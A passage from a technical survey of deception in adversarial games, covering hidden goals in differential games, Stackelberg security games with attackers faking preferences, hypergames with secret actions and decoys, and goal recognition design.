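| Worst case | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With even odds, both defences average 3.5. Ang and colleagues' defender could guarantee only 3 on this grid because it had to choose before seeing each move. The more lopsided the prior, the more a defender gains by using it, but doing so leaves the less likely goal poorly protected. If losing the right-hand corner would be catastrophic, 2 may be too little, even if that corner is rarely the goal.

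Exaggeration can still work against a defender that expects deception. Suppose that the harbour is 10 from the start and the airfield 12, on separate roads, and that a road of length 3 joins them. The priors are again 0.6 for the harbour and 0.4 for the airfield. Under the progress rule, an attacker that wants the airfield incurs a penalty of 5 on the direct road, because 7 of its 12 units of length count as progress towards the harbour. It does better to walk to the harbour first, with no penalty, and then to the airfield, with a penalty of 3. The defender knows that it may do this but cannot tell it from an attacker that really wants the harbour, so protecting the harbour, the likelier goal, is still better on average. A defender that guarded against the worst case would protect the harbour with probability only 0.65 when the attacker took the harbour road. The penalty for the feint would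 then rise from 3 to 6.5, but the penalty for an attacker that really wanted the harbour would fall from 10 to 6.5. The defender can increase the penalty for this feint only by protecting the harbour less well against attackers that want it.

An attacker may also be uncertain about the defender. *Evasive Path Planning Under Surveillance Uncertainty* (Gilles and Vladimirsky, 2018) studies an evader that knows an observer's possible locations but not its actual one. Both sides fix their plans in advance, so neither can learn anything on the way. The evader can minimise either its worst-case or its average exposure. In the average-case game, it may need to choose randomly among several paths. If a single path is optimal in that game, it is also optimal in the worst case.

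### Hidden targets and hidden speeds

Differential games use differential equations to model vehicles that steer continuously instead of choosing among roads. In recent work on these games, one player often knows something the other has to infer, such as the target.

Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2025), in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, describe how the informed player controls what it reveals. It chooses at random among a few actions, with probabilities that depend on its type, and each action moves the observer's belief to a different place. The beliefs must average out to the one before. On the road map, the observer sees the link road with probability 0.8 and the direct road with probability 0.2, and

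0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.6

Game theorists call this *splitting* a belief. It helps the attacker when it gives a lower average cost than revealing nothing. From the first junction onwards, the attacker's average cost is 5.0 if both types always take the link road and 4.6 if they split the belief as above. An attacker can therefore do better by revealing a little information than by staying as ambiguous as possible.

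Splitting also makes these games easier to solve. A vehicle can steer in infinitely many directions, but with two possible targets the informed player needs to randomise over at most two actions at a time, and the observer over at most three. Ghimire and colleagues find the observer's strategy through a second, "dual" game, in which the observer keeps a running account with an entry for each type the other player might be, instead of tracking a belief. The progress rule and the Eater's rule are similar, since they use distances and past allocations rather than the probability of a goal.

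The result holds under fairly general conditions. In *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2024) credit Cardaliaguet with proving in 2007 that such games have a value. They extend the approach to games in which the informed player must stay within certain limits, as in a one-on-one matchup in football.

Hexner's homing game, in which only one player knows the target, is a standard test case. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* solves a version with two possible targets that lasts one unit of time. The informed player moves as if it had no particular target until about halfway through the game, then heads openly for the real one. It waits because keeping its rival ignorant is at first worth more than a head start, and it turns when waiting any longer would make it miss the target.

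This clean switch occurs in Hexner's game but not in every such game. The same paper studies a drone that chooses between two landing zones while an adversary tries to interfere. How the drone should reveal its choice depends on both sides' positions and on what the adversary believes. The new solver updates the drone's plan in about 70 milliseconds, which is fast enough for use during flight. When random disturbances affected the adversary's speed, updating the plan at every step lowered the drone's average cost, though the benefit varied widely between runs.

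An attacker may also hide what it can do. In *Deception in Differential Games*, Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues (2024) consider a turret that must turn to face two attackers before they reach a target region, without knowing exactly how fast they can move. From some starting positions, the attackers can force the turret to guess by moving below their top speed. *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (2026) considers a similar problem, in which a single defender tries to catch two attackers whose top speeds may differ. The defender sees exactly how fast each attacker has moved so far, which gives it a lower limit on that attacker's top speed but no upper limit. Only a fast attacker can therefore disguise its type, by holding back. When attackers hide their goals instead, either type can imitate the other if it is willing to make the detour.

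Milzman and Maity (2026), in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, give a more general account of hidden abilities. Their informed player has one of two types, which differ in how strongly its controls affect its own movement. In any equilibrium of the kind they study, both types move identically up to a certain time, and after that each plays as if its type were known. Because this player does not randomise, the observer's belief stays at the prior until that time and then jumps to certainty, whereas on the link road it stops partway. Finding the best deception then mostly means finding the best time to end it. In a pursuit game where the types' advantage changes over time, the best time fell partway through, so hiding the type for a while was better than revealing it at once or hiding it to the end.

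In this equilibrium, the informed player chooses its plan before it learns its type. Milzman and Maity acknowledge that it may prefer to abandon the plan once it knows its type. They leave that problem to later work, along with what the observer should believe after seeing a movement that neither type was supposed to make.

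## Defenders who commit first and attackers who fake their preferences

Milzman and Maity's informed player may want to abandon its plan once it learns its type. A player that could commit to a plan in advance would avoid this problem, and defenders in security settings often can commit. Police who patrol the same airport every day can choose how often to visit each terminal, knowing that they can't hide these frequencies and that an attacker will study them.

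In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and responds. In a *Stackelberg security game*, the leader is a defender with too few guards to cover every target, so it commits to a probability of guarding each one. The attacker learns these probabilities through surveillance and picks a target without knowing where the guards will be that day. A guard at that target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, though the two sides may value the targets differently. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems built on this model. ARMOR schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS assigns air marshals to flights.

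The usual solution is a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. The defender commits to the strategy that is best for itself, given that the attacker will choose its own best target. If several targets are equally good for the attacker, it chooses the one the defender prefers.

### What commitment is worth

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B, and both sides get 0 if the attack fails. If the defender guards A with probability c and B the rest of the time, the attacker's expected gain is 3(1 − c) from attacking A and c from attacking B. These are equal when c is 3/4. The attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favor by choosing A, and the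 defender loses 1/4 on average.

The defender can come close to making the attacker break ties in the defender's favor. If the defender guards A with probability 0.74, attacking A is worth 0.78 to the attacker and attacking B only 0.74.

If both sides moved at the same time, the defender would still guard A three quarters of the time, but it would lose 1/2 instead of 1/4. The attacker could not attack A every time, because the defender would then always guard A. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks each target half the time. Commitment helps the defender because it can't later switch to guarding A more often, so the attacker can choose A every time.

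This advantage disappears when the game is zero-sum. If the attacker gained 1 from either target, the defender would guard each half the time and lose 1/2 on average, whether or not it announced these probabilities. Korzhyk and colleagues note that Stackelberg and simultaneous play give the same answer in every finite two-player zero-sum game, so against a rational attacker the defender gets the value of the game either way. The defenders in the zero-sum games of the last two sections would therefore neither gain nor lose by publishing their probabilities.

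### When the attacker may not be watching

A defender often doesn't know whether the attacker has studied its patrols, and in some games the difference matters a great deal. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a leader who commits to playing each of two actions with equal probability earns 2.5. If the other player can't see the commitment, the only equilibrium requires a different strategy and gives the leader 1.

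In security games, the defender can usually use the same strategy whether it commits first or moves at the same time as the attacker. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also an equilibrium strategy for simultaneous play if the attacker strikes only one target and any guard that can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them. The airport meets this condition, but the air marshals don't, because they have to fly complete tours. Even so, in tests on 1,000 random games for each combination of settings, the Stackelberg and equilibrium strategies conflicted in less than 6 per cent of games with a single attack, and that share fell to zero as the number of possible tours grew.

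Conflicts were much more common when the attacker could strike several targets at once. In one example, a defender with one guard faces two simultaneous attacks on three targets. The defender loses 11 if the first target is attacked while unguarded and 10 if it is attacked while guarded. An attack on either of the others loses it 3, or nothing if the target is guarded. If the attacker is watching, the defender should guard the first target two thirds of the time, which sends both attacks elsewhere and limits its average loss to 5. If the attacker isn't watching, guarding the first target doesn't deter an attack and saves only 1, so the defender leaves it open. The attacker then hits it, and the defender loses 12.5 on average.

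When the defender commits first, an attacker that can see the patrols doesn't need to know what the defender wants, but the defender needs to know how much the attacker values each target. The defender usually has to learn this from the attacker's behaviour.

### Lying to a defender that learns

A defender can learn an attacker's preferences by trying different patrols and seeing which target the attacker chooses each time. An attacker that realises this can respond as if it had other preferences. In the example with targets A and B, suppose the attacker behaves as though A were worth only 1. The defender concludes that it should guard each target half the time. The attacker then attacks A and earns 1.5 instead of 0.75, while the defender's loss doubles to 1/2.

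Gan and colleagues proved a similar result for security games generally, as did Nguyen and Xu (2019) in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*. If the attacker can imitate any preferences, one of its best lies leads the defender to play its *maximin* strategy, the strategy with the best worst-case result. The lie is usually to pretend to want exactly what the defender fears. A defender can work out its maximin strategy without knowing anything about the attacker, so in this case it gains nothing by learning about the attacker.

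The attacker still can't move the guard wherever it likes. In an example from Nguyen and Xu, a defender facing an honest attacker would guard each of three targets a third of the time. By faking its preferences, the attacker gets the defender to leave the third target unguarded, which raises the attacker's payoff from 1/3 to 1 and lowers the defender's from 1/3 to 0. The attacker would gain 2 from an unguarded first target, but the defender has the most to lose there and wouldn't leave it unguarded whatever preferences the attacker faked.

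Nguyen and Xu also show that an attacker has no reason to lie about its preferences in a zero-sum security game, because the defender already plays its maximin strategy when the attacker is truthful. Such an attacker may still want to hide which target it is heading for.

The best lie may be quite different in other kinds of Stackelberg games. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower free to invent any payoffs can always compute its best lie efficiently. But the leader still receives at least its maximin payoff as long as the follower keeps acting on its invented payoffs.

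### Two kinds of poacher

In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) look for a better response than giving up on learning. In their main example, a ranger patrols one of two conservation areas and a poacher attacks one. The poacher's type depends on black-market prices, which change over the year. He is equally likely to be type A, who values area 1 much more than area 2, or type B, who values them equally.

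| | Area 1, caught | Area 1, succeeds | Area 2, caught | Area 2, succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger's payoff | 1 | −1 | 0.99 | −1 |
| Type A's payoff | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Type B's payoff | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Against type A, the ranger should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. Type A then expects 0 from either area and attacks area 1, and the ranger earns 1/2. Against type B, the ranger should divide its time evenly between the two areas, and the ranger earns 0.

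The ranger could test which type an honest poacher is by patrolling area 1 three fifths of the time, because type A would then attack area 1 and type B would attack area 2. But type A does better by imitating type B. The ranger then divides its time evenly, and type A attacks area 1 for an average payoff of 1 instead of 0. Type B has no reason to imitate type A.

The solution is a *policy*, which specifies in advance how the ranger will patrol after identifying each type. The best policy uses almost the same patrols as before. When the ranger believes it faces type B, it patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so that type B prefers area 2. The ranger loses almost nothing by doing this, because it values the two areas nearly equally. A type A poacher now has to attack area 2 to pass for type B, and its expected payoff there is −1/3, so it does better to behave honestly and get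 0.

| Situation | Ranger's payoff against type A | Against type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types are honest | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Type A imitates type B, ranger unaware | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranger uses one patrol for both types | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranger uses the best policy | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.2475 |

The policy recovers 99 per cent of what the ranger would get against honest poachers. To do this, it gives up the tie-breaking rule of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, under which type B would have attacked the area the ranger preferred.

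All this depends on the type A poacher continuing to behave like type B. Once the ranger has settled on a patrol for type B, the poacher would earn 1 by attacking area 1. Gan and colleagues assume that it will not, which is reasonable for a poacher who comes back every week and would expose the lie by changing its behaviour, but much less so for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

### The cost of a good policy

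A policy that makes honesty the best choice for every type always exists, and the best such policy earns the leader at least as much as using a single strategy against all types. Finding the best one is difficult because followers of one type may pretend to be another to get the strategy meant for it. The leader therefore has to consider all types together, whereas with honest followers it could solve a separate problem for each. Gan and colleagues proved that with k types, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/k of the best possible payoff unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For a small, fixed number of types, an exact solution is practical.

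After identifying an attacker's type, the defender can draw at random from several pairs of patrol and expected attack. In one example with three equally likely types, this earns the defender 2/3, while no policy without the extra randomness earns more than 1/3. If the defender also requires honesty to be the best choice for every type, it can find the best randomised policy efficiently with a linear program.

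Gan and colleagues tested their policies on randomly generated games, varying how strongly the two sides' interests conflicted. The policies earned considerably more than the best single strategy and came close to what the leader would earn from honest followers. In most cases, the same was true of a leader who simply believed a lying follower, though deception did more damage when there were more follower types. The researchers suggest that helpful and harmful lies tend to cancel out in random games. A lie helps the leader in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, where the follower pretends to value mutual cooperation, the leader commits to cooperating, and each loses 1 instead of 2.

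These results are less reassuring for security, where the two sides' interests conflict. Nguyen and Xu found that imitation caused the defender significant losses in their simulations of security games. In the paper on learning defenders, Gan and colleagues report that their policies for security games did significantly better than ignoring manipulation. Those policies are easier to compute because they optimise a different measure of quality, and one version works even when the defender knows nothing about which attacker types are possible.

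### Attackers that make mistakes

So far, the attacker has always chosen its best target, or the best target for the type it was imitating. Under *quantal response*, better targets are only more likely choices. If U(j) is what the attacker can expect from target j, then

probability of attacking j = exp(λ · U(j)) / sum over all targets k of exp(λ · U(k))

The parameter λ measures how rational the attacker is, much as β does in the goal recognizers described earlier. When λ is zero, the attacker chooses a target at random, and as λ grows, the attacker becomes almost certain to pick the best one.

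In the example with targets A and B, the Stackelberg defence makes both equally attractive, so a quantal attacker chooses each target half the time, whatever its λ. The defender loses 1/2 instead of the 1/4 it expected. If the defender knows that λ is 2, it should guard A only about 64 per cent of the time, which makes A more tempting and reduces the loss to about 0.44. If λ is 50, it should guard A about 73 per cent of the time, for a loss of about 0.28.

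Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, study this problem in computer networks, with the defender as the deceiver. The defender places a decoy at one point in the network. The attacker knows the probability that the decoy is at each location but can't tell it from a real system. The defender commits to the probabilities that would work best against a quantal attacker.

Rahman and colleagues used networks of 8 and 16 nodes with real software vulnerabilities and scored their severity with two versions of a standard system, which gave four games. In each game, they combined six values of λ that the defender might assume with six that the attacker might really have. The quantal defence beat the ordinary Stackelberg defence in all 144 cases. In 24 of these, the defender assumed the correct λ, so its strategy could not have lost except through a computing error. It also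 won the 120 cases where the assumption was wrong, so even a poor estimate of λ can be useful.

The size of the advantage varied greatly. In the 16-node game with the newer severity scores, it was 0.03 to 0.49 points on a payoff of about −77, or less than 1 per cent. The Stackelberg defence left five nodes equally attractive to the attacker, and its expected payoff of −76.92 assumed that the attacker would break the tie in the defender's favour. Quantal attackers spread their attacks over all five, and the defender got about −77.4. With the older scores, the tied nodes differed much more in value to the defender, which got about −80 instead of the expected −63.1.

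Rahman and colleagues also report advantages of 46 to 175 per cent, but these come from a separate test in which they varied the payoffs in 25 ways and rescaled them each time. Such percentages depend partly on where zero falls on the payoff scale, so the differences in points are easier to interpret.

They also tried attackers that followed other rules. A quantal defence designed for λ = 2 outperformed the Stackelberg defence against 12 of 18 attackers, roughly matched it against two, and did slightly worse against four. Those four mostly or always chose a single best target, as the Stackelberg defence assumes. The researchers acknowledge that their attackers don't learn and that both networks use the same eight vulnerabilities.

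Quantal response is only one model of human error. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, point out that researchers don't agree on which model fits people best. They train a neural network on past attacks to predict how well a defence will work, without choosing a model in advance. They do not consider attackers that manipulate the data. Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games*, describe a single deceptive attacker that controls only some of the attacks a defender learns from but still causes significant losses.

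### How much of this is goal recognition

These models involve very little goal recognition in the sense of the earlier sections. The poacher's secret is how much it values each area, and the ranger learns this from complete attacks instead of the first steps of a route. Most of the analysis leaves out even this learning and has the attacker report a type directly. In Rahman and colleagues' game, the defender doesn't infer anything. *The Art of Manipulation* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2022) comes closer because its attacker plans a series of attacks over several time steps to mislead a learning defender, but the attacker isn't traveling to one hidden goal.

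A separate Stackelberg model would add little to zero-sum games about routes, because Ang and colleagues' linear program already finds the best fixed probabilities for a defender whose attacker chooses its route in response. Commitment could matter if the two sides valued targets differently, for example if the attacker cared most about the harbour and the defender about the airfield. The defender would then have to learn what the attacker valued as well as where it was going, and the attacker could lie about both.

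The ranger's policy would be hard to transfer to such a game. It works because a poacher posing as type B has to attack where type B would. An actor that feints towards a decoy drops the pretence before it arrives, so the defender can't penalise the deception in the same way. Gan and colleagues expect that if followers can drop their act, a policy could still guarantee the leader at least as much as the best single strategy would. In the poaching example, that guarantee is 0, compared with 0.2475 when the poacher has to keep up the act.

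## Games in which one side misperceives the game

The ranger in the poaching example does not know which type of poacher it faces, but it knows that both types exist and what each one wants. A Bayesian equilibrium likewise assumes that both sides share knowledge of the map, the candidate goals and their prior probabilities. Deception often works because the two sides do not share this knowledge. An attacker may have a way in that the defender has never thought of, or may break into a machine without suspecting that it is a fake. Bayes' rule can't correct such a mistake, because if a player initially assigns the truth zero probability, no observation can raise it.

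In 1977, Bennett proposed the *hypergame*, a model in which players may hold different, possibly wrong, views of the game they are playing. Since 2020, Abhishek Kulkarni, Jie Fu and several collaborators have used hypergames to compute deceptive strategies, often with the defender as the deceiver.

### Levels of misperception

*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) illustrates the idea with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player, here called the novice, does not know that scissors exists. The other player, the expert, knows all three moves. To the novice, paper is always the better move because it beats rock and draws with paper. In the table, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

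| Level | What the players know | Novice plays | Expert plays | Expert's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both know all three moves | Each move a third of the time | Each move a third of the time | 0 |
| 1 | Novice doesn't know scissors, and expert doesn't realise this | Paper | Each move a third of the time | 0 |
| 2 | Novice doesn't know scissors, and expert realises this | Paper | Scissors | 1 |

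A level-0 hypergame is an ordinary game that both players see correctly. At level 1, the players see different games and neither realises it. At level 2, at least one player knows that the other sees a different game. Higher levels add players' beliefs about each other's beliefs.

Playing paper is *subjectively rational* for the novice, even though it loses. Under the definition in *Deceptive Labeling* (Kulkarni, Luo and colleagues, 2020), this means that paper is a best response, in the novice's view of the game, to something the expert might rationally do in that view. The novice expects the expert to play paper too, so scissors comes as a complete surprise. Trencsenyi and colleagues compare this to Bennett and Dando's 1979 analysis of the fall of France, in which one side failed to recognise an option open to the other.

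In a hypergame equilibrium, the same strategies must be an equilibrium in every player's view of the game. This game has no such equilibrium, because the only equilibrium in the novice's view has both players choosing paper, and an expert who expected paper would switch to scissors. Kulkarni, Fu and their collaborators instead work out what is subjectively rational for the deceived player, then look for a strategy that exploits it.

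### Winning regions

These games take place on a graph, where an attacker tries to reach a target state and a defender tries to stop the attacker from ever reaching it. At each state, one designated player chooses the next move, and both players see every move. There are no scores, so solving a game means finding the states from which each player can win.

When both players know the game, a program can find these states by working backwards. The attacker's *winning region* starts as the set of targets. The program adds any state where the attacker moves and at least one move leads into the region, and any state where the defender moves and every move leads into it. It repeats this until there are no more states to add. The defender can win from all the remaining states.

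An attacker wins *surely* from a state if it can reach a target in a finite number of steps whatever the defender does. It wins *almost surely* if it can reach a target with probability 1, though there may be no limit on how long this takes. The two winning regions are the same if both players know the game, but may differ if one player misperceives it.

### A secret action

Kulkarni and Fu (2021), in *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception*, give the attacker actions that the defender doesn't know about. Their smallest example has four states. Play starts at state 2, where the defender moves to state 1 or state 3. The attacker then chooses between one ordinary action and one secret action. From state 3, both actions lead back to state 2. From state 1, only the secret action leads to the target, state 0.

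A defender that knew about the secret action would move to state 3 every time and never lose. A defender that doesn't know about it sees no way for the attacker to reach the target, so both moves look safe. Kulkarni and Fu assume that it then chooses at random, giving each safe-looking move a nonzero probability. If the defender moves to state 1 a tenth of the time, the attacker has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting its opportunity within 44 visits to state 2, and will eventually get it with probability 1.

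| Defender's picture | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the secret action | Attacker wins surely | Defender wins | Defender wins |
| Leaves it out | Attacker wins surely | Attacker wins almost surely | Attacker wins almost surely |

While the attacker waits, it must use only the ordinary action at state 3. The secret action would take the attacker to the same place, but the defender would see that action and then always move to state 3.

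To find such strategies in larger games, Kulkarni and Fu build a combined game in which each state records the position and the set of actions the defender knows about. Their algorithm looks for a set of these states that the attacker can stay inside indefinitely, whichever safe-looking moves the defender makes. The attacker must also have some chance of getting closer to a win from every state in the set.

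Kulkarni and Fu prove that secret actions never enlarge the attacker's sure winning region. A move that keeps the defender safe against all of the attacker's actions also keeps it safe against any subset of them, so a truly safe move always looks safe to a defender who knows only some of the actions. The attacker can't rule out that the defender will choose such a move every time.

They also tried the method on a capture-the-flag game on a 5-by-5 grid. The attacker can jump over walls and cut through fences, and the defender expects neither. Against a fully informed defender, the attacker could win from 6,133 of the 6,388 game states. Deception let it win almost surely from 237 of the other 255. When the attacker had to take the flags in a fixed order without colliding with the defender, deception let it win from 144 of the 156 states where it would otherwise have lost.

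These figures depend on the defender choosing at random every time. In the four-state game, a defender could instead toss a coin once to pick one of the two moves and then stick to it. Half the time it would settle on state 3 and never lose, without ever learning that it was in danger.

### A target in the wrong place

Hiding an action makes dangerous moves look safe. If the defender is wrong about where the target is, safe moves can also look dangerous, and the attacker may then be able to win surely.

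*Deceptive Labeling* gives an example of failed goal recognition with eight states, in which the attacker wants to reach state 5 but the defender is certain from the start that the target is state 2. At state 4, the defender can move to state 3 or state 5. Moving to state 3 would keep it safe, but the attacker could then move to state 2, so the defender believes this move loses. The defender therefore moves to state 5, and the attacker wins.

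If the defender perceived the game correctly, the attacker could win only from states 5, 6 and 7. The defender's misperception adds state 4 to the attacker's sure winning region. If the defender also chooses at random among moves that look equally good to it, the attacker wins almost surely from every state reachable from the start.

### How the deceived player finds out

The attacker can't exploit this mistake from every state. From state 3, the attacker could move to state 4, expecting the defender to move to state 5. But the defender believes that the attacker was one step from its target at state 3. A rational attacker would not have moved away, so the defender would realise that it had misperceived the game.

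A *stealthy* strategy avoids moves like this. The attacker makes only moves that are subjectively rational in the defender's picture until it reaches a state from which it can win regardless of what the defender knows. To find such a strategy, Kulkarni and colleagues start with a graph that tracks what has happened in both players' pictures. They delete the attacker's moves that would look irrational to the defender and the defender's moves that it would consider irrational for itself. They then solve the remaining game by working backwards.

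A defender that sees an action it thought impossible can add that action, and perhaps others, to those it believes the attacker can take. In Kulkarni and Fu's example, if you see somebody jump five stairs at once, you can infer that they could also jump three or four. In capture the flag, a defender that sees the attacker jump in one direction infers that it can jump in all four. Kulkarni and Fu suggest that in a game with an element of chance, where the defender sees only the results of actions, an attacker might be able to use a secret action without revealing it, because the defender could attribute the result to an action it already knew about.

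The defender learns less from an action that was possible but irrational, because the action shows that its view of the game is wrong but not how. Masters and Sardina's self-modulating recognizer has the same limitation. Neither test detects a deceiver whose every move is rational for a goal it isn't pursuing.

The stealth condition is also lenient. If the defender believes that the attacker has already lost, it accepts any move from the attacker, because no move is better than another for a player who cannot win. A real observer might wonder why the attacker was still manoeuvring.

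### Defenders that set decoys

In computer networks, the deceiver is often the defender, who sets up a decoy machine that looks real. Kulkarni and Fu (2020), in *A Theory of Hypergames on Graphs for Synthesizing Dynamic Cyber Defense*, study a simulated network of six hosts. The attacker must take over two particular hosts and avoid decoys, but doesn't know that one of the other hosts is a decoy. The defender can respond to the attacker's moves by suspending some of the services on one host. Hiding the decoy increases the number of states from which the defender can win from 131 to 193. These 193 include the starting state, from which the attacker believes it can win.

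Kulkarni, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Decoy Allocation Games on Graphs with Temporal Logic Objectives*, work out where to place decoys by counting the states from which the defender can steer the attacker into a decoy before the attacker completes its mission. In one example, the defender has two decoys and four possible sites.

| Decoys at | States protected |
|---|---|
| j | 2 |
| k | 4 |
| l | 2 |
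| m | 3 |
| k and m | 7 |
| k and l | 8 |

Decoys at k and l together protect two states that neither protects on its own, because every move the attacker considers rational from those states leads to one that k or l already protects. Adding up what each decoy protects separately would miss these two states and favour k and m. The paper's algorithm finds k and l because it places one decoy at a time and recalculates the whole protected region before choosing the next. This is much faster than trying every combination.

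The paper also states that decoys together always protect at least as many states as the sum of the numbers they protect separately. Its example contradicts this. One state appears in the lists for both j and k, so the two decoys together protect five states, while their separate counts add up to six.

### Traps and fake targets

Kulkarni, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs*, add a second kind of decoy, the fake target. A trap hides the true, in Bell and Whaley's terms, by looking like an ordinary state, so it catches only attackers whose routes happen to pass through it. A fake target, which shows the false, can also draw attackers off their routes because it looks like something they want.

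In one test, a cat protected two pieces of cheese from a mouse on a 7-by-7 grid. The best place for the first trap was next to a piece of cheese, where it blocked the mouse's path. A trap there protected the cheese in 28 per cent of the states from which the mouse would otherwise have won, and a second trap raised this to 50 per cent. The best place for the first piece of fake cheese was the centre of the grid, where it could draw the mouse away from the real cheese.

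The paper proves that a fake target protects at least as many states as a trap in the same place, provided that the attacker always takes the quickest route to what it believes is a target. If the attacker instead chooses at random among all moves that keep it in a winning position, the two kinds of decoy are equally good, because the attacker doesn't prefer quicker routes and a nearby target doesn't change how it moves.

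The 2024 paper also proves that the defender can protect at least as many states against an attacker that takes the quickest route as against one that moves at random. The defender is the deceiver here, and a random opponent gives it no advantage because it can already predict the quickest route. In Kulkarni and Fu's 2021 paper, the deceiver's extra wins did depend on its opponent moving at random, because it would otherwise have had to plan for an opponent that might make the right choice every time.

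Like the earlier algorithm, the one in the 2024 paper is *greedy*, meaning that at each step it adds the decoy that helps most. This does not always produce the best set of decoys. In a randomly generated game with 150 states, the first two fake targets it chose protected 79.2 per cent of the states that the attacker could otherwise have won, while another pair would have protected 80.6 per cent. When each new decoy adds less the more decoys there already are, a greedy search always achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible result. Kulkarni and colleagues claim the same guarantee for the opposite case, where decoys reinforce each other, but it does not hold in general. Suppose two decoys protect one state each when used alone but a hundred together, and a third protects two. A greedy search with two decoys to place would choose the third one first and could then no longer place the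 pair that protects a hundred.

In both papers on decoy placement, the defender deceives the attacker in states where the attacker believes it is winning. Because the attacker regards the defender as beaten, nothing the defender does looks irrational, so the requirement to be stealthy doesn't restrict the defender. An experienced intruder might still be suspicious if a defender left one valuable machine easy to reach. The 2024 paper does not model what an attacker does once it suspects deception, because the attacker's behaviour could become too complex.

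### When the deceiver is wrong

To use any of these strategies, the deceiver must know exactly what the other side gets wrong. In the game with secret actions, it must also know how the defender will revise its view of the game and that the defender will keep choosing at random. The papers on labelling and decoy placement also assume that each side knows the other is rational within its own view of the game, although they drop the assumption of shared knowledge of the game itself.

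In the win-or-lose games on graphs, a deceiver loses little by misjudging its opponent, because it relies on deception only in states where it would lose to a fully informed opponent anyway. If the defender in the four-state game already knows about the secret action, the attacker circles between states 2 and 3 forever, as it would have without the deception. At first the attacker can't tell whether the defender knows or it has just been unlucky. The model ignores the time the attacker wastes and the risk of staying in view, which would matter to a real intruder. A defender that misjudges an attacker may also have used its budget on decoys that don't work.

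Mistakes can do more harm when the deceiver gives up a safe strategy. The expert in rock-paper-scissors can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing at random. If it instead plays scissors because it believes its opponent is a novice who doesn't know about scissors, it wins 1 if it is right. But an opponent who is only pretending to be a novice would play rock, and the expert would lose 1. Playing scissors is therefore worthwhile only if the expert is more likely to be right than wrong. The opponent may also be mistaken, because the expert may have seen through the pretense and play paper. Each player can be sure that it is reasoning one level further than the other, and nothing in the game shows which of them is right until they move.

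Recent work has done more to describe misperceptions than to establish what an opponent believes. Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies that apply hypergames to interacting agents. They found that practical systems often use simplified versions of the theory, and that the field lacked a formal language for writing hypergames down. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) introduces a logic-based language for this purpose, along with new equilibrium concepts for players who perceive the game differently. A program can use the language to work out what follows from a given misperception, but someone has to identify the misperception first.

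A deceiver that isn't sure how its opponent sees the game could assign a probability to each view the opponent might have. But an opponent that knew these probabilities could exploit them, for example by pretending to be a novice just often enough to keep the expert playing scissors. To allow for this, the expert would have to model what its opponent knows about the expert's uncertainty, which again requires the kind of shared knowledge that hypergames were meant to do without.

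## Changing the environment so that goals show earlier

An observer that controls the building or network can close routes that suit several goals before anyone sets off, so that actors have to choose between the goals sooner. A closed route works the same way whatever the actor believes, while a rule for interpreting behaviour may stop working once the actor learns it. But to decide which routes to close, the observer still has to assume something about how actors choose between them.

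### Worst-case distinctiveness

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) introduced and named this problem in *Goal Recognition Design*. In their example, passengers enter an airport hall at the middle of one side and walk to domestic gates in one far corner or international gates in the other. Keren and colleagues assume that passengers take a shortest route, that every move has its intended result, and that the observer sees everything.

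A layout's *worst-case distinctiveness* measures how well it hides goals. It is the largest number of steps an actor can take before its goal becomes certain, or more exactly, the length of the longest sequence of actions that could begin an optimal plan for either of two different goals. In the airport example, it is 4, because a passenger can walk straight across the hall before turning. A single barrier in front of the entrance reduces it to 0 without lengthening the route to either goal, since everyone then has to turn left or right at once.

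The two-goal grid from earlier sections is the same hall with one fewer row. Its worst-case distinctiveness is 3 because an agent can take three steps up the middle column before its goal becomes clear. Blocking the first of those steps reduces the value to 0, and both corners are still five moves from the start.

To calculate the measure, Keren and colleagues run a planner for two imaginary actors at once, one for each goal. The actors start together and may separate once. The planner minimizes a total in which each shared step counts slightly less than two separate steps, so the best joint plan keeps the actors together for as long as possible. The difference is too small for a detour to lower the total, so both stay on shortest routes. With more than two goals, the program repeats this for every pair and takes the largest result.

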